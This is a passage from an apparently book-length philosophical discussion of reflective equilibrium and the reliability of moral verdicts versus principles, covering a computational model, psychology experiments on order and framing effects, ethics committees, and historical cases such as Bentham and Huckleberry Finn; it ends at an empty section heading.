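Maya's problem involves one verdict and one principle, but in reflective equilibrium people have to adjust many of each at once. In *Making Reflective Equilibrium Precise* (2021), Claus Beisbart, Gregor Betz and Georg Brun turned this method into a model that a computer can run.

The model starts with a list of sentences, their negations, and the arguments that connect them. A person's *commitments* are the sentences she accepts, and can include both verdicts and principles. Her *theory* is a consistent set of sentences meant to systematize her commitments. The model scores each combination of commitments and theory on three things:

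- *Account* (A) measures how well the theory's consequences match her present commitments.
- *Systematicity* (S) measures how much follows from how few sentences.
- *Faithfulness* (F) measures how much of her starting commitments she has kept.

Each has a maximum of 1. With the default weights, the total score is

Z = 0.35A + 0.55S + 0.10F

To calculate account, the model adds a penalty of 1 for each commitment that the theory contradicts or fails to imply, and 0.3 for each consequence of the theory on which she has no view. It divides the total by the number of sentences on the list, counting a sentence and its negation once, then squares the result and subtracts the square from 1. Faithfulness works the same way, with a penalty of 1 for each starting commitment she drops or reverses and none for new ones. Systematicity is 1 − ((t − 1)/c)², where t is the number of sentences in the theory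 and c is the number that follow from it, including the theory itself.

The computer chooses the theory that best fits the starting commitments, revises the commitments to fit the theory, then looks for a better theory. It stops when neither the theory nor the commitments change.

For a small example, suppose the list contains premise 1 and four verdicts. Premise 1 implies three verdicts that Tom accepts, and also implies that the sheriff should hang the prisoner, which Tom rejects. He has no view yet on premise 1 itself. These are three of his options:

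| Option | A | S | F | Z |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Accept premise 1 and the hanging | 1 | 1 | 0.96 | 0.996 |
| Accept premise 1 but still reject the hanging | 0.96 | 1 | 1 | 0.986 |
| Reject premise 1 and use his four verdicts as the theory | 1 | 0.64 | 1 | 0.802 |

The computer first selects premise 1 as the theory and then reverses Tom's verdict on the hanging. The reversal depends on the weights. Keeping the verdict lowers account by 0.04, and giving it up lowers faithfulness by 0.04. Account has more weight, so he gives it up. If the weights were 0.25 for account, 0.45 for systematicity and 0.30 for faithfulness, he would keep the verdict as an exception that his theory can't explain.

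The outcome also depends on which principles are on the list. Suppose someone adds the principle that people should do whatever has the best consequences without knowingly punishing the innocent. It implies all four of Tom's verdicts, so he can accept it, keep them all and get a perfect score of 1. But if the same principle is split into two sentences, one about consequences and one about innocence, accepting it with all four verdicts scores only about 0.989. Accepting premise 1 and the hanging would then score higher, at about 0.998, though the way a principle is divided into sentences shouldn't decide whether the prisoner hangs.

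Williamson gives a similar warning about degrees of freedom, since a mathematician can encode several numbers in a single one. Any measure of simplicity needs some prior view about what counts as one principle. The model's measure also has the odd result that any one-sentence theory gets the maximum score for systematicity, even if the sentence is a single verdict. If Tom gave up three of his four verdicts and used the remaining one as his whole theory, he would score 0.964, far more than he gets for keeping all four as a list.

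The model also gives every starting commitment the same weight. Tom would lose as much for giving up the belief that torturing children for fun is wrong as for changing his mind about a dying friend's ashes. In Maya's case, the weight of a verdict depended on how reliable it was, but faithfulness depends only on whether Tom started with the commitment. A Moorean would want to protect some commitments much more than others.

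Later simulations tested whether people who start with different commitments would end up agreeing. In *Does Reflective Equilibrium Help Us Converge?* (2023), Andreas Freivogel found that the process increased agreement but didn't lead everyone to the same result. Freivogel and Sebastian Cacean then compared several versions of the model under many combinations of weights, and found that how well the process worked depended on both the version and the weights. Some of the added agreement may come from the scoring, which rewards the same kind of short theory for everyone. Two people who begin with opposite verdicts on the sheriff could both end up accepting premise 1 merely because it is the shortest theory on the list.

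## Experiments on how reliable verdicts and principles are

How far Maya should trust her verdict depended on its typical error, and the numbers in that example were invented. Psychologists can't measure the real error directly, because nobody has an answer key for moral questions. But they can ask people the same question twice and change something that shouldn't matter, such as the wording or the day. If the two answers contradict each other, at least one is wrong. This test gives only an upper limit on people's reliability, since someone could give the same wrong answer both times.

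### The order of the cases

Schwitzgebel and Cushman (2012, *Expertise in Moral Reasoning?*) gave professional philosophers and two other groups pairs of moral dilemmas and varied which one came first. The order affected the philosophers' verdicts about as much as the other groups'.

In a larger follow-up study, *Philosophers’ Biased Judgments Persist Despite Training, Expertise and Reflection*, Schwitzgebel and Cushman recruited 497 people with graduate degrees in philosophy and 921 with graduate degrees in other subjects. Participants all judged a version of the trolley case, in which someone throws a switch to divert a runaway boxcar. They also judged either the footbridge case or a variant in which someone drops the man through a trapdoor instead of pushing him. They rated each case from 1 (extremely morally good) to 7 (extremely morally bad).

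| Act | Average rating when it came first | Average rating when it came second |
|---|---|---|
| Throwing the switch | 3.2 | 4.2 |
| Dropping the man | 4.8 | 4.3 |
| Pushing the man | 5.5 | 5.2 |

People who had just condemned pushing or dropping a man tended to judge flipping the switch more harshly, and its average rating moved from slightly good to slightly bad. The share who rated flipping the switch and pushing the same rose from 24 per cent when the switch came first to 45 per cent when pushing came first.

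Schwitzgebel and Cushman tried to eliminate the order effect by telling half the participants to think of arguments on both sides and other ways to describe each case, and by making them wait at least 15 seconds before answering. These participants took about twice as long as the others, but the order of the cases affected them just as much. Participants who already knew the trolley problem, claimed expertise on it, or had held a stable opinion about it beforehand were no less affected. Among professors who specialized in ethics, 26 per cent rated the two cases the same when the switch case came first, and 56 per cent did when it came second. Only 99 of these professors were in that comparison, so a modest benefit from expertise might not have shown up.

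This counted against the *expertise defence*, the reply that philosophers' judgments might be better than laypeople's. Daily Nous' *Intuitive Expertise in Moral Judgments* explains that this reply was available because most early experiments had tested only laypeople. Kauppinen, in *Who's Afraid of Trolleys?*, still defends the use of thought experiments. He argues that philosophers' skill lies in considering a case in its theoretical context, alongside other relevant cases, so nobody should expect them to do better on isolated examples. That is a fair point about how philosophers work, but it is less reassuring given that the philosophers who were told to consider other versions of the case did not do better.

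The table also shows that some verdicts are much more stable than others. The rating of the switch moved by a full point, and the rating of pushing by only 0.3. Most people already find the switch a close call, so a small influence can change their verdict. The experiment didn't include the sheriff case, but it seems more like pushing, since few people find it a close call.

### Do principles move too?

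Methodists may not be able to rely on principles to correct unstable verdicts, because the principles people accept can be unstable too. In the 2012 study, the philosophers also said whether they accepted the *doctrine of double effect*, on which it is worse to harm someone as a means of saving others than as a side effect of saving them. The doctrine would explain why pushing is worse than throwing the switch. Of those who had seen the switch first, 62 per cent accepted the doctrine, compared with 46 per cent of those who had seen pushing first. It seems that the order affected their verdicts and they then chose a principle to match.

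The larger study didn't replicate this result. There, 59 per cent of philosophers accepted the doctrine after seeing the switch first and 62 per cent after seeing it second, a difference that could easily be chance. But Schwitzgebel and Cushman found other signs that principles follow verdicts. They asked whether harming someone face to face is morally better or worse than harming someone less personally, when the harm helps several others. Of the philosophers who had judged the trapdoor case, 32 per cent said it was better, compared with 22 per cent of those who had judged the pushing case. Non-philosophers were more likely to accept the doctrine of double effect after the pushing case (60 per cent) than after the trapdoor case (50 per cent), although the doctrine treats the two alike because both use the man as a means.

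The evidence on principles is therefore more mixed than the evidence on verdicts. When people's principles changed, it was probably because they had based them on the verdicts they had just given. Such a principle, like Maya's, can't provide an independent check on those verdicts.

### How the question is worded

In the best-known experiment on wording, Amos Tversky and Daniel Kahneman asked people in 1981 to imagine a disease expected to kill 600 people and to choose between two programmes to fight it. One would save 200 people for certain. The other had a one-in-three chance of saving everyone and a two-in-three chance of saving no one. Seventy-two per cent chose the certain programme, but only 22 per cent did when the researchers described its outcome as 400 deaths.

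Philosophers' choices also change with the wording. In Schwitzgebel and Cushman's versions of the problem, 32 per cent of philosophers took the gamble when the question was worded in terms of how many people would be saved, and 79 per cent did when it was worded in terms of how many would die. The figures for other academics were 43 and 83 per cent.

*Valence framing effects on moral judgments* (McDonald, Graves and colleagues, 2021) combined 146 experiments of this type, with 49,564 participants. When different people saw the two wordings, the average effect was 0.50 standard deviations. With an effect of that size, a random person from the group that the wording favours would give a higher rating than a random person from the other group about 64 per cent of the time, compared with 50 per cent if there were no effect. Small studies with weak results seemed to be missing from the literature,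 probably because journals are less likely to publish them. After correcting for this, McDonald and colleagues estimated the effect at 0.22, which lowers the 64 per cent to about 56.

By their count, about 85 per cent of the effects in this average came from the disease problem or a variant of it. In the original problem, both programmes save 200 people on average, so the choice is nearly a tie unless someone has strong views about risk. The other scenarios together also showed a clear effect, but the meta-analysis gives little idea of how much wording could change people's verdicts on the sheriff case.

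Some critics doubt that the two wordings mean the same thing. David Mandel suggests that people interpret "200 people will be saved" as "at least 200", which would make the certain programme more attractive in that version. Schwitzgebel and Cushman reply that experts on framing should know that the numbers are meant to be exact, yet the wording influenced them as much as it influenced other people.

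### How many people does the wording change?

*The (un)reliability of moral judgments* points out that everyone can agree that irrelevant factors affect some people's judgments in some cases, and that the worry depends on how many people and how many cases. In 2016, Joanna Demaree-Cotton concluded from her meta-analysis that about 80 per cent of moral intuitions don't change when the question is reworded, and that intuitions are therefore fairly reliable. Joshua May has likewise argued that framing affects only a minority of moral judgments, and only slightly.

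McDonald and colleagues object that Demaree-Cotton got her figure by subtracting one group's answers from the other's, which gives only the smallest share of people who could be affected. Suppose that 60 per cent of one group approve of an act under the first wording and 40 per cent of another group approve under the second. The 20-point gap could mean that 20 per cent of people would change their answer. It could also mean that everyone would, if the 60 per cent who approve under the first wording would disapprove under the second and the other 40 per cent would do the reverse.

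To find out how many people change their judgment when the wording changes, researchers have to show both wordings to the same person. Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2021), in *Moral framing effects within subjects*, did this for four kinds of framing effect and concluded that their results strengthen the case against the reliability of some moral judgments. A weakness of this design is that people may notice they are answering the same question again and try to be consistent.

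Even if Demaree-Cotton's figure is right and a fifth of answers flip when the wording changes, people can be right at most 90 per cent of the time on average across the two wordings, because at most one of two contradictory answers is right. In *Do framing effects debunk moral beliefs?*, McDonald, Yin and colleagues (2019) argue similarly against May that framing would be a problem for moral judgments even if his estimates were correct. How serious the problem is depends on how someone uses a verdict. A verdict with a 90 per cent chance of being right deserves some weight, but it would be rash to reject a well-supported theory on that verdict alone.

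Other irrelevant factors matter to different degrees. A 2015 meta-analysis by Justin Landy and Geoffrey Goodwin found that disgust, for example from a bad smell in the room, influences moral judgment less than many psychologists had claimed. How researchers ask for the verdict may matter more. *Moral preference reversals*, by Landy, Lemli and colleagues, found in six studies with 719 people in total that which of two acts people judged morally better could depend on how the researchers asked. Shoppers show the same pattern when they choose one product but put a higher price on the other.

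### Asking again a week later

A simpler test is to ask the same question again. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) gave 288 people six dilemmas in which someone could kill one person to save several. Participants rated on a seven-point scale whether the character should do it, then rated the same dilemmas six to eight days later with only the characters' names changed. On average, 14 per cent switched sides of the scale between sessions. The correlation between a person's two ratings was 0.66, where 1 would be perfect agreement and 0 none.

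By the same reasoning as before, a reversal rate of 14 per cent means that people can be right at most 93 per cent of the time. But the rate varied a lot between dilemmas. In one, poison gas is leaking towards five workers, and someone can redirect it towards a single worker. A fifth of people reversed their verdict. In another, a surgeon can kill a healthy patient and use his organs to save five others. Only 8 per cent reversed their verdict, and 70 per cent gave exactly the same rating both times.

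Changing your mind is not a defect if you have thought of a good reason to. To check whether people had such reasons, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong asked 241 of the same people a third time, about a week later. Reasoned changes should have lasted, but people who had changed once were more likely to change again. About 16 per cent said they had changed their minds after thinking about a dilemma or discussing it with someone, and these people made less than a fifth of the reversals. These self-reports also suggest that most reversals were not reasoned, though they are weak evidence because people don't always know why they change their minds.

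### Are general claims steadier?

An earlier thesis, Rehren's *On the Stability of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), used much of the same data and compared verdicts with general moral statements. The statements came from a questionnaire that other researchers had given to 127 people three times over several years. One statement was that it is wrong for rich children to inherit a lot of money while poor children inherit nothing.

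| What people judged | Time between answers | Share of answers that reversed |
|---|---|---|
| Six dilemmas | 6–8 days | 14%, then 12% |
| General moral statements | about 2.5 years | 13–20%, depending on the topic |
| General moral statements | about 1 year | 10–15%, depending on the topic |

Rehren had expected answers to the dilemmas to be less stable than answers to the general statements, but concluded that they were about equally stable. If anything, his table suggests that answers to the general statements were more stable, because people changed as many answers to the dilemmas in a week as they did to the statements in a year or more. But psychologists write dilemmas to be difficult, and nobody chose the statements for their difficulty. The participants and rating scales also differed. A fairer comparison would test the same people on easy and hard examples of both over the same period.

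The statements are also narrower than premise 1 of the sheriff argument, which is meant to cover every act. A person might agree with premise 1 every time a psychologist asks and still give it up the first time she hears about the sheriff. Retests can't detect this because participants never see the case that would change their minds.

### Who gets the kidney?

The dilemmas about gas and boxcars are far-fetched. In *On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024), participants instead decided which of two imaginary patients should get the only available kidney, a choice that hospitals really face. They judged 60 pairs of patients in each of up to ten sessions over two weeks. Six of the pairs came up in every session, with the patients and their details in a different order. The main results come from 52 people.

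In one repeated pair, the first patient would gain 10 years of life, has one elderly dependent and has waited five years. The second would gain 20 years, has no dependents and has waited three. They also differ in weight and in how much they could work afterwards. Participants split almost evenly between the two, and on average each chose the patient they usually favoured only 86 per cent of the time. In an easier pair, one patient would gain 20 years and has two dependents, while the other would gain five years and has none. Nearly everyone chose the first patient, and individuals stuck to their choice 99 per cent of the time.

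Boerstler and colleagues estimated how much each person cared about each detail, and used these estimates to score every patient for that person. On the controversial pairs, people wavered most when their own scores for the two patients were close. They took longer over the answers that departed from their usual choice, so haste doesn't seem to explain the wavering. Some may have thought the two patients had equally strong claims and, because they had to pick one, looked inconsistent without making a mistake.

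A larger study in the same area, *Moral Change or Noise?* (Keswani, Cousins and colleagues, 2025), had similar results. It analysed 404 people who had each completed at least three sessions, and found that they changed their answer to a repeated pair 6 to 20 per cent of the time, depending on the pair. Some of the steadier participants came to rely on fewer details as the sessions went on. Keswani and colleagues say that choices alone can't show whether these participants were tired or had worked out what mattered to them. This makes it hard to justify counting the later answer as the better one.

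The problem also arises when companies pay people to rate AI systems' answers and then train the systems on the ratings. *RLHF May Not Reflect Genuine Preferences* (2026) examines cases in which the same person rated an identical answer differently. In 57 per cent of them, the content gave people no plausible basis for a stable preference. In another 32 per cent, the person could reasonably have judged the answer from more than one point of view. For example, someone gave 87 and later 54 to a neutral reply about whether a celebrity is a good role model. The sample is small but, like the kidney studies, it suggests that people mostly contradict themselves where they have no settled view.

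This is fairly encouraging for a Moorean. The verdicts people want to hold fixed are the ones they find obvious, and these hardly vary from day to day, so random error is unlikely to explain them. A shared bias still could.

### What people give up

Psychologists have also studied which one people actually revise when a principle and a verdict conflict.

Zachary Horne, Derek Powell and John Hummel (2015) first asked people how far they agreed with a utilitarian principle about saving the most lives, and most agreed strongly. Then they presented a single counterexample, the case of a surgeon who could kill one patient to save five. Nearly everyone said he shouldn't, and afterwards they agreed less with the principle. In a second experiment, the change was still there several hours later.

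Williamson criticizes philosophers for this habit, but the participants had a better reason for it. Many had probably never thought about such a case, so it gave them new information about what the principle implies. Someone who agrees less with the principle could also still accept that saving the most lives is usually right, which is what a defender of hedged principles would recommend.

Renée Elio and Francis Jeffry Pelletier (1997) studied the same choice without any moral content. Suppose someone accepts that if the pump is running, water comes out, and also that the pump is running. Then she learns that no water is coming out. She can remove the contradiction by giving up either the rule or the particular fact that the pump is running. In problems of this form, people gave up the rule more readily. The preference was stronger when the problem came with a realistic story than when it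 used abstract symbols.

So ordinary people seem to lean towards Chisholm's particularism. This might be sensible, because most everyday rules have exceptions (the pipe may be blocked) and people can often check a particular fact by looking. But neither reason applies straightforwardly in ethics. A utilitarian thinks that premise 1 has no exceptions, and nobody can check by looking whether a hanging is wrong. The experiment shows which claim people tend to reject when they face a contradiction, but they could be rejecting the wrong one.

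### Abstract and concrete questions

People sometimes hold a principle and a conflicting verdict without noticing. Shaun Nichols and Joshua Knobe (2007) described a universe in which earlier events completely cause everything that happens, including every human decision. They asked some students whether anyone in that universe could be fully morally responsible for what they do, and 86 per cent said no. They told other students about a man in the same universe who falls in love with his secretary and burns down his house to kill his wife and three children. Of these students, 72 per cent said he was fully morally responsible.

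If nobody in that universe can be responsible, then this man isn't responsible. Since the two groups were similar, many students must have been inclined to give both answers. Nichols and Knobe suspected that the horror of the crime distorted the concrete verdict. In another experiment, 64 per cent said that a man in such a universe could be fully responsible for raping a stranger, but only 23 per cent said the same about a man cheating on his taxes. The tax case is concrete too, so concreteness alone can't explain why people blame the murderer.

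A later meta-analysis by Adam Feltz and Florian Cova found that emotion has only a very small effect on such judgments, which weakens this apparent support for the principle. Eddy Nahmias and Dylan Murray suggest that many people misread the abstract description, taking it to mean that people's own thoughts and desires make no difference to what they do. Anyone who believed that would naturally deny that people are responsible. On this account, the answer to the abstract question rests on a confusion, which the story of the murder helps prevent by making it plain that the man acted on his desires.

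The experiment shows that the form of a question can largely determine which side of a philosophical dispute a person takes, but it can't show whether general or particular judgments are better. Someone who relies on a seemingly obvious verdict or principle should ask the question in the other form before deciding how obvious the answer is.

### Disliking the conclusion

One might suspect that a Moorean response is just a well-known reasoning error. Jonathan Evans, Julie Barston and Paul Pollard (1983) gave people short arguments and asked whether the conclusion followed from the premises. Here is one of the arguments:

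1. No nutritional things are inexpensive.
2. Some vitamin tablets are inexpensive.
3. So some vitamin tablets are not nutritional.

The conclusion follows, but it is hard to believe. The table gives the share of people who accepted each kind of argument as valid.

| | Believable conclusion | Unbelievable conclusion |
|---|---|---|
| Valid argument | 89% | 56% |
| Invalid argument | 71% | 10% |

The believability of a conclusion heavily influenced the participants' answers, even though it has nothing to do with whether the conclusion follows. Psychologists call this *belief bias*. The participants had to judge only validity, so those who rejected the argument about vitamins made a mistake.

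A Moorean doesn't make that mistake, because she accepts that the sheriff argument is valid. If she were asked whether the vitamin argument is valid, she should say yes. If she were asked whether vitamin tablets are nutritional, she could still say yes, and conclude that one of the premises is false. (The first one is, as anyone who has bought lentils knows.)

Belief bias is still a danger to her in two ways. First, people who dislike a conclusion may find fault with steps they would have accepted in another argument. So if a meat eater reads Rachels's argument and quickly spots a flaw, she should ask whether she would have seen it in an argument for something she liked. The pure Moorean response is more honest in this respect, since it doesn't involve claiming to have found a flaw. Second, people accepted 71 per cent of the bad arguments whose conclusions they already believed (bottom left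 of the table), so a person with a firm verdict will probably also be too easily impressed by arguments for it.

### Rules that beat the judges they copy

In some fields where the correct answers can be checked, psychologists have compared people's judgments directly with rules. Lewis Goldberg (1970) used data on 29 clinical psychologists who had each judged, from personality-test scores, whether each of 861 patients was psychotic or neurotic. For each psychologist, he found the weighted sum of the test scores that best matched that psychologist's judgments. On average, these formulas predicted the patients' actual diagnoses slightly more accurately than the psychologists did.

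Robyn Dawes collected several such results in "The Robust Beauty of Improper Linear Models in Decision Making" (1979). The numbers below are correlations with the true outcome, so higher is better.

| What the judges predicted | Judges | Formulas copied from the judges | Equal weight on every factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Psychosis or neurosis | 0.28 | 0.31 | 0.34 |
| Graduate students' grades | 0.33 | 0.50 | 0.60 |
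| Professors' later ratings of graduate students | 0.19 | 0.25 | 0.48 |

A copied formula contains nothing except what the judge was already doing. It can do better because it does the same thing every time. Suppose a judge's implicit rule has a correlation of 0.5 with the outcome, and her actual judgments have a correlation of 0.8 with her rule, because she gets tired or distracted. If her departures from the rule are pure noise, her own accuracy is only

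0.5 × 0.8 = 0.4

The last column of the table shows that giving every factor the same weight worked better than using the judges' own weights, although people still had to choose the relevant factors and say which way each one counted.

Later reviews have confirmed the main finding. In a meta-analysis, Esther Kaufmann and Werner Wittmann (2016) found that formulas built to imitate judges were on average more accurate than the judges themselves. They found no clear evidence that this advantage depended on the field or the judges' expertise. It was larger when accuracy was measured against an objective outcome than when it was measured against someone's opinion.

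### Why this transfers poorly to ethics

The kidney studies show that it is possible to extract principles from people's moral verdicts, but not that people should then obey them. Boerstler and colleagues fitted a rule to each participant's choices in each session, and the rules matched about 89 per cent of those choices in the main study. Someone could let such a rule decide for them and so avoid wavering from day to day.

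But nobody can tell whether this would make the decisions better. Goldberg could check the psychologists' judgments against the patients' diagnoses, but no later event shows which patient should have had the kidney. How long each patient lived would settle it only for someone who already thinks that years of life are all that matters, which is part of what people disagree about. The lack of an outcome to check against also affects human judges. Schmittat and Burgmer (2020), in *Lay Beliefs in Moral Expertise*, point out that people become experts by getting accurate feedback and adjusting, so without it they are unlikely to develop much moral expertise. That may be why the ethics professors did no better with the boxcars.

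Without an outcome, we also can't check the assumption that explained why the formula did better than the judge, which was that her departures from her rule are noise. Sometimes they are justified. The psychologist Paul Meehl imagined a formula that predicts quite accurately whether a professor will go to the cinema on a given evening. Anyone who learns that the professor has just broken his leg should ignore the formula. Meehl distrusted intuition and thought that people see such exceptions far too often, but he accepted that some are real. Moral particularists in effect think that they are very common in ethics.

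The prisoner's innocence might be a broken leg for premise 1, meaning a relevant fact that the rule leaves out. A utilitarian will say that it only looks like one. Retests can help a little, because departures from a rule that come from tiredness or distraction should disappear when people answer again. If people refuse to hang the prisoner every time, their refusal isn't noise, so the utilitarian has to show that it is a bias.

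## What committees, philosophers and moral history show

The people in these experiments mostly judged imaginary cases alone, in a few minutes. Ethics committees have more time, and their members have to convince one another about real decisions. The best-known example is the US National Commission for the Protection of Human Subjects, which worked from 1974 to 1978. Congress asked it to recommend rules for research on fetuses, children, prisoners and other people researchers could easily exploit, and most of its recommendations became federal regulations. Albert Jonsen, a member, and the philosopher Stephen Toulmin, who worked with the commission, later cited it as evidence that people can agree about cases without agreeing about principles.

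### Agreement without shared reasons

Five of the eleven members were scientists, and the rest included lawyers and theologians. Toulmin (1982), in *Equity and Principles*, recalls that the members, whom many outsiders had expected to disagree widely, came close to agreement on almost every recommendation, as long as they took one difficult class of cases at a time and compared it with clearer ones. But they "could not agree why they agreed". When they asked which principles justified the recommendations, the Catholics cited Catholic principles and the humanists cited humanist ones.

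Toulmin thinks the members were plainly surer of their recommendations, such as those on the consent researchers need before studying five-year-olds, than of the principles they cited. He thinks the principles added no support to the recommendations and only connected each member's verdicts to the rest of their religious or philosophical outlook.

In *The Abuse of Casuistry* (1988), Jonsen and Toulmin defend the method they had seen used, *casuistry*, which is reasoning about a new case by comparing it with settled ones. A casuist starts from paradigms, examples of cruelty or fairness so clear that even a small child recognises them, and considers how the new case differs. The word got its bad name in the seventeenth century, when Blaise Pascal accused Jesuit priests of using the method to excuse almost anything.

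Suppose a committee has to decide whether researchers may take a blood sample from a healthy five-year-old. It is clearly fine to take one from an adult who understands the study and agrees to it. It was clearly wrong for government doctors at Tuskegee to leave hundreds of Black men with syphilis untreated for decades and deceive them about it. The child can't consent as the adult can, but the risk is tiny and a parent can speak for her. The committee might allow the sample if the parent agrees and the child doesn't object. If the researchers wanted spinal fluid instead, the greater risk and pain would count against allowing it.

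A casuist, like Chisholm's particularist, puts verdicts about particular cases before principles, but needn't agree with Dancy that moral thought can do without them. She needs a way to tell which cases are morally significant, and *Getting Down to Cases* raises this problem for Jonsen and Toulmin. In a dispute about research on human embryos, for instance, paradigm cases alone can't settle whether to compare the embryo to a child or to a tissue sample, and people who choose different comparisons will reach different verdicts.

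### How independent were the members?

Agreement among people with different starting points is some evidence for their verdict, as with Huemer's witnesses to the getaway car. But the members of the commission were less independent than their religions and professions suggest. Jonsen's *The Birth of the Belmont Report* reports that the scholars who informed the commission's work unanimously rejected a utilitarian approach. Congress had set up the commission to protect research subjects, soon after newspapers exposed the Tuskegee study and in the aftermath of the civil rights movement. A Catholic and a humanist of that time could disagree about God and still share the conviction that researchers must not sacrifice individuals for the public good. Their agreement is therefore weak evidence against a utilitarian, who rejects that conviction.

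Committee members also have reasons to agree that are unrelated to being right. Benjamin (1995), in *The Value of Consensus*, quotes the chairman of a later presidential commission, who argued that a body with no power except persuasion needs near unanimity to have any effect. Members may then hide their differences behind vague wording, or settle for a compromise. Benjamin's example of a compromise is from a British committee on fertility treatment, chaired by the philosopher Mary Warnock. Some people thought an embryo had the same moral status as an adult, and others thought its status was much lower. The majority recommended allowing research on embryos for up to 14 days after fertilisation. A member could support this rule while still thinking the research was wrong, so agreement on a recommendation doesn't always show that members agree on the moral question.

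Benjamin doesn't think the National Commission's agreement was of this kind. He calls it an *overlapping consensus*, John Rawls's term for agreement that people reach from different premises. But he also describes a hospital ethics committee that spent two years trying to decide whether pregnant Jehovah's Witnesses could refuse life-saving blood transfusions, as other adult Witnesses could. Its members couldn't agree, so they described the competing principles and left the decision to the patient and her doctor.

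The National Commission had a similar difficulty with one question about children. If an epidemic like polio made research urgent, could that research put children at more than minimal risk without benefiting them? In *Albert Jonsen*, a 2004 interview for the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS), Jonsen says that the commission had no answer. Its members thought the decision would have to wait for an actual emergency, when someone could look at the details. This was probably the commission's closest equivalent to the sheriff's problem, since it set the claims of a few innocent people against the safety of many, and comparing cases didn't settle it.

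### The principles the commission published

Toulmin's story leaves out that the commission did agree on some principles. Congress had told it to identify the basic ethical principles of research on people, and it did so in the *Belmont Report*. According to Beauchamp, the philosopher who drafted the report, respect for persons applies to informed consent, beneficence to the assessment of risks and benefits, and justice to the selection of subjects.

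The members also agreed less than it seems. In HHS's *Tom Beauchamp*, another interview from 2004, Beauchamp says the members completely agreed on the three headings. But when he asked the staff director what the principles meant, the director said he wasn't sure, and wasn't sure the commission knew either. Beauchamp had to find out by talking to the members. They thought his first draft was too philosophical and had him take out Kant and Mill. At the end, Toulmin himself spent a day with Jonsen and Beauchamp going over every word.

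The three principles resemble Ross's prima facie duties, because each has weight but none always overrides the others. The members therefore had to settle conflicts case by case. Jonsen says they believed in principles but worked as casuists. He also thinks that allowing exceptions is dangerous, since unscrupulous people will look for exceptions that benefit them.

Beauchamp repeatedly checked his drafts for consistency with the commission's other reports. To the extent that he fitted the principles to recommendations the members had already made, the principles couldn't independently test those recommendations, any more than Maya's principle about promises could test the verdicts she built it from. The commission's principles were still useful to hospital review boards, which hadn't heard its discussions. Toulmin describes a similar development in ancient Rome. The city's first judges were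 priests, who could settle disputes without citing rules because people trusted them. Romans began to rely on rules when the city grew and had to appoint junior judges whom people trusted less. Toulmin's account, like Cueni and Queloz's, explains why officials need principles, but it gives no reason to think the principles are more accurate than the verdicts.

### What philosophers believe

In late 2020 the organisers of the PhilPapers Survey surveyed academic philosophers on 100 philosophical questions. About 23 per cent of those invited, or 1,785 people, completed the survey. One question read "Moral principles: moral generalism or moral particularism?" According to PhilPeople's *Survey Results*, 984 people answered it. Fifty-five per cent accepted or leaned towards generalism, 34 per cent accepted or leaned towards particularism, and most of the others gave a different answer. Another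 175 skipped the question or said they didn't know enough about it.

The question was optional for most respondents, so those who answered may have been unusually interested in it. But the organisers also assigned it to a random sixth of respondents. Counting people who skipped it, generalism led by 44 to 31 per cent in that group, compared with 46 to 29 among everyone who saw the question.

The poll shows that particularism is a serious minority view, but it doesn't show how many philosophers trust verdicts over principles. The survey didn't define its terms, and generalists can still give up a principle whenever a verdict contradicts it. Other answers are only slightly more helpful. Forty-nine per cent of respondents counted intuition-based philosophy among the most useful or important methods, but people have intuitions about principles too. Thirty-one per cent accepted or leaned towards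 consequentialism, and 22 per cent said that one ought to push the man off the footbridge. Some consequentialists may have trusted their verdict over their theory, but others may have thought that pushing would do more harm than good in the long run. Also, only 21 per cent of respondents chose consequentialism and no rival theory, which is close to the share who said that one ought to push.

Even a clear majority of philosophers would be limited evidence about which view is true. Philosophers learn from the same books and teachers, and the order in which cases are presented affects their judgments as much as other people's.

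### Bentham against the verdicts of his time

History seems to offer a better test, because people now think they know who was right. In eighteenth-century England, sex between men was a capital crime, and most people thought it should be. Around 1785, the utilitarian Jeremy Bentham wrote an essay on whether the law should punish it. His principle of utility allows a punishment only if it prevents more harm than it causes. The men consented and enjoyed themselves, so Bentham looked for harm to others.

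Some writers said the practice made men weak, but Bentham answered that it had been common among the Greeks and Romans, who were formidable soldiers. Others said it would reduce the population, and he replied that by this reasoning monks deserved to burn too. He granted that most people found the act disgusting, but denied that their disgust was a reason to punish anyone. He wrote that he had spent years looking for a good enough reason for such severe laws and had found none.

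This is a strong example for a methodist. Bentham kept his principle, rejected a verdict that nearly everyone around him held, and reached a conclusion that many people now find obvious. A Moorean of 1785 could have very confidently held the popular verdict fixed. But she would have had good reason to doubt it, because disgust and custom could explain why people held it whether or not it was true.

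The example gives less support to premise 1 of the sheriff argument. Bentham could have reached the same conclusion from the weaker principle that the state shouldn't punish people for harmless acts. In manuscripts from the 1770s, the principle of utility also led him to defend torture in some circumstances, a conclusion that many admirers of his essay on sex reject. Other philosophers started from principles and supported the law. Kant, for example, condemned sex between men as a violation of humanity in one's own person.

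Bentham's reasoning did not change the law either. He never published the essay, which first appeared in 1978, eleven years after Parliament legalised private sex between men over 21 in England and Wales.

### Sympathy against principle

Jonathan Bennett's paper "The Conscience of Huckleberry Finn" (1974) seems to support the opposite conclusion. In Mark Twain's novel, Huck, a white boy, helps Jim escape from slavery. As they near free territory, Huck's conscience begins to trouble him. Jim belongs to Miss Watson, who has never done Huck any harm, and Huck believes he is helping to rob her. He decides to turn Jim in, but when he meets two men hunting for runaways, he can't do it and lies to protect Jim. Afterwards he thinks he has done wrong because he was too weak to do right.

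Bennett contrasts Huck with two people who held to their principles. In 1943 the Nazi leader Heinrich Himmler told SS generals that it was hard to see hundreds of corpses lying together, and praised them for going through with the killing while, he said, remaining decent. On Bennett's reading, Himmler saw sympathy as a weakness that duty had to overcome. Jonathan Edwards, an eighteenth-century American theologian, taught that God would torment sinners forever and that the saved would watch without pity. Bennett thinks Edwards's morality was even worse than Himmler's, because Edwards approved of eternal torment. He also finds no sign that Edwards felt any sympathy for the sinners.

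Bennett thinks people should sometimes act against their sympathies. For example, a mother should hand her sick child to a doctor even if the child screams. He thinks people need principles for times when their sympathy fails them, but should also revise principles that conflict badly with it.

Huck's verdict on the case was that he ought to turn Jim in, which agreed with his principle. His sympathy for Jim wasn't a verdict, so the story doesn't show a verdict prevailing over a principle. Nomy Arpaly has suggested that Huck was responding to Jim's humanity without realising that it mattered morally. If so, his reluctance was a response to good evidence, but he couldn't have used it in a Moorean response, because he had no confidence that helping Jim was right.

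### What changed minds about slavery

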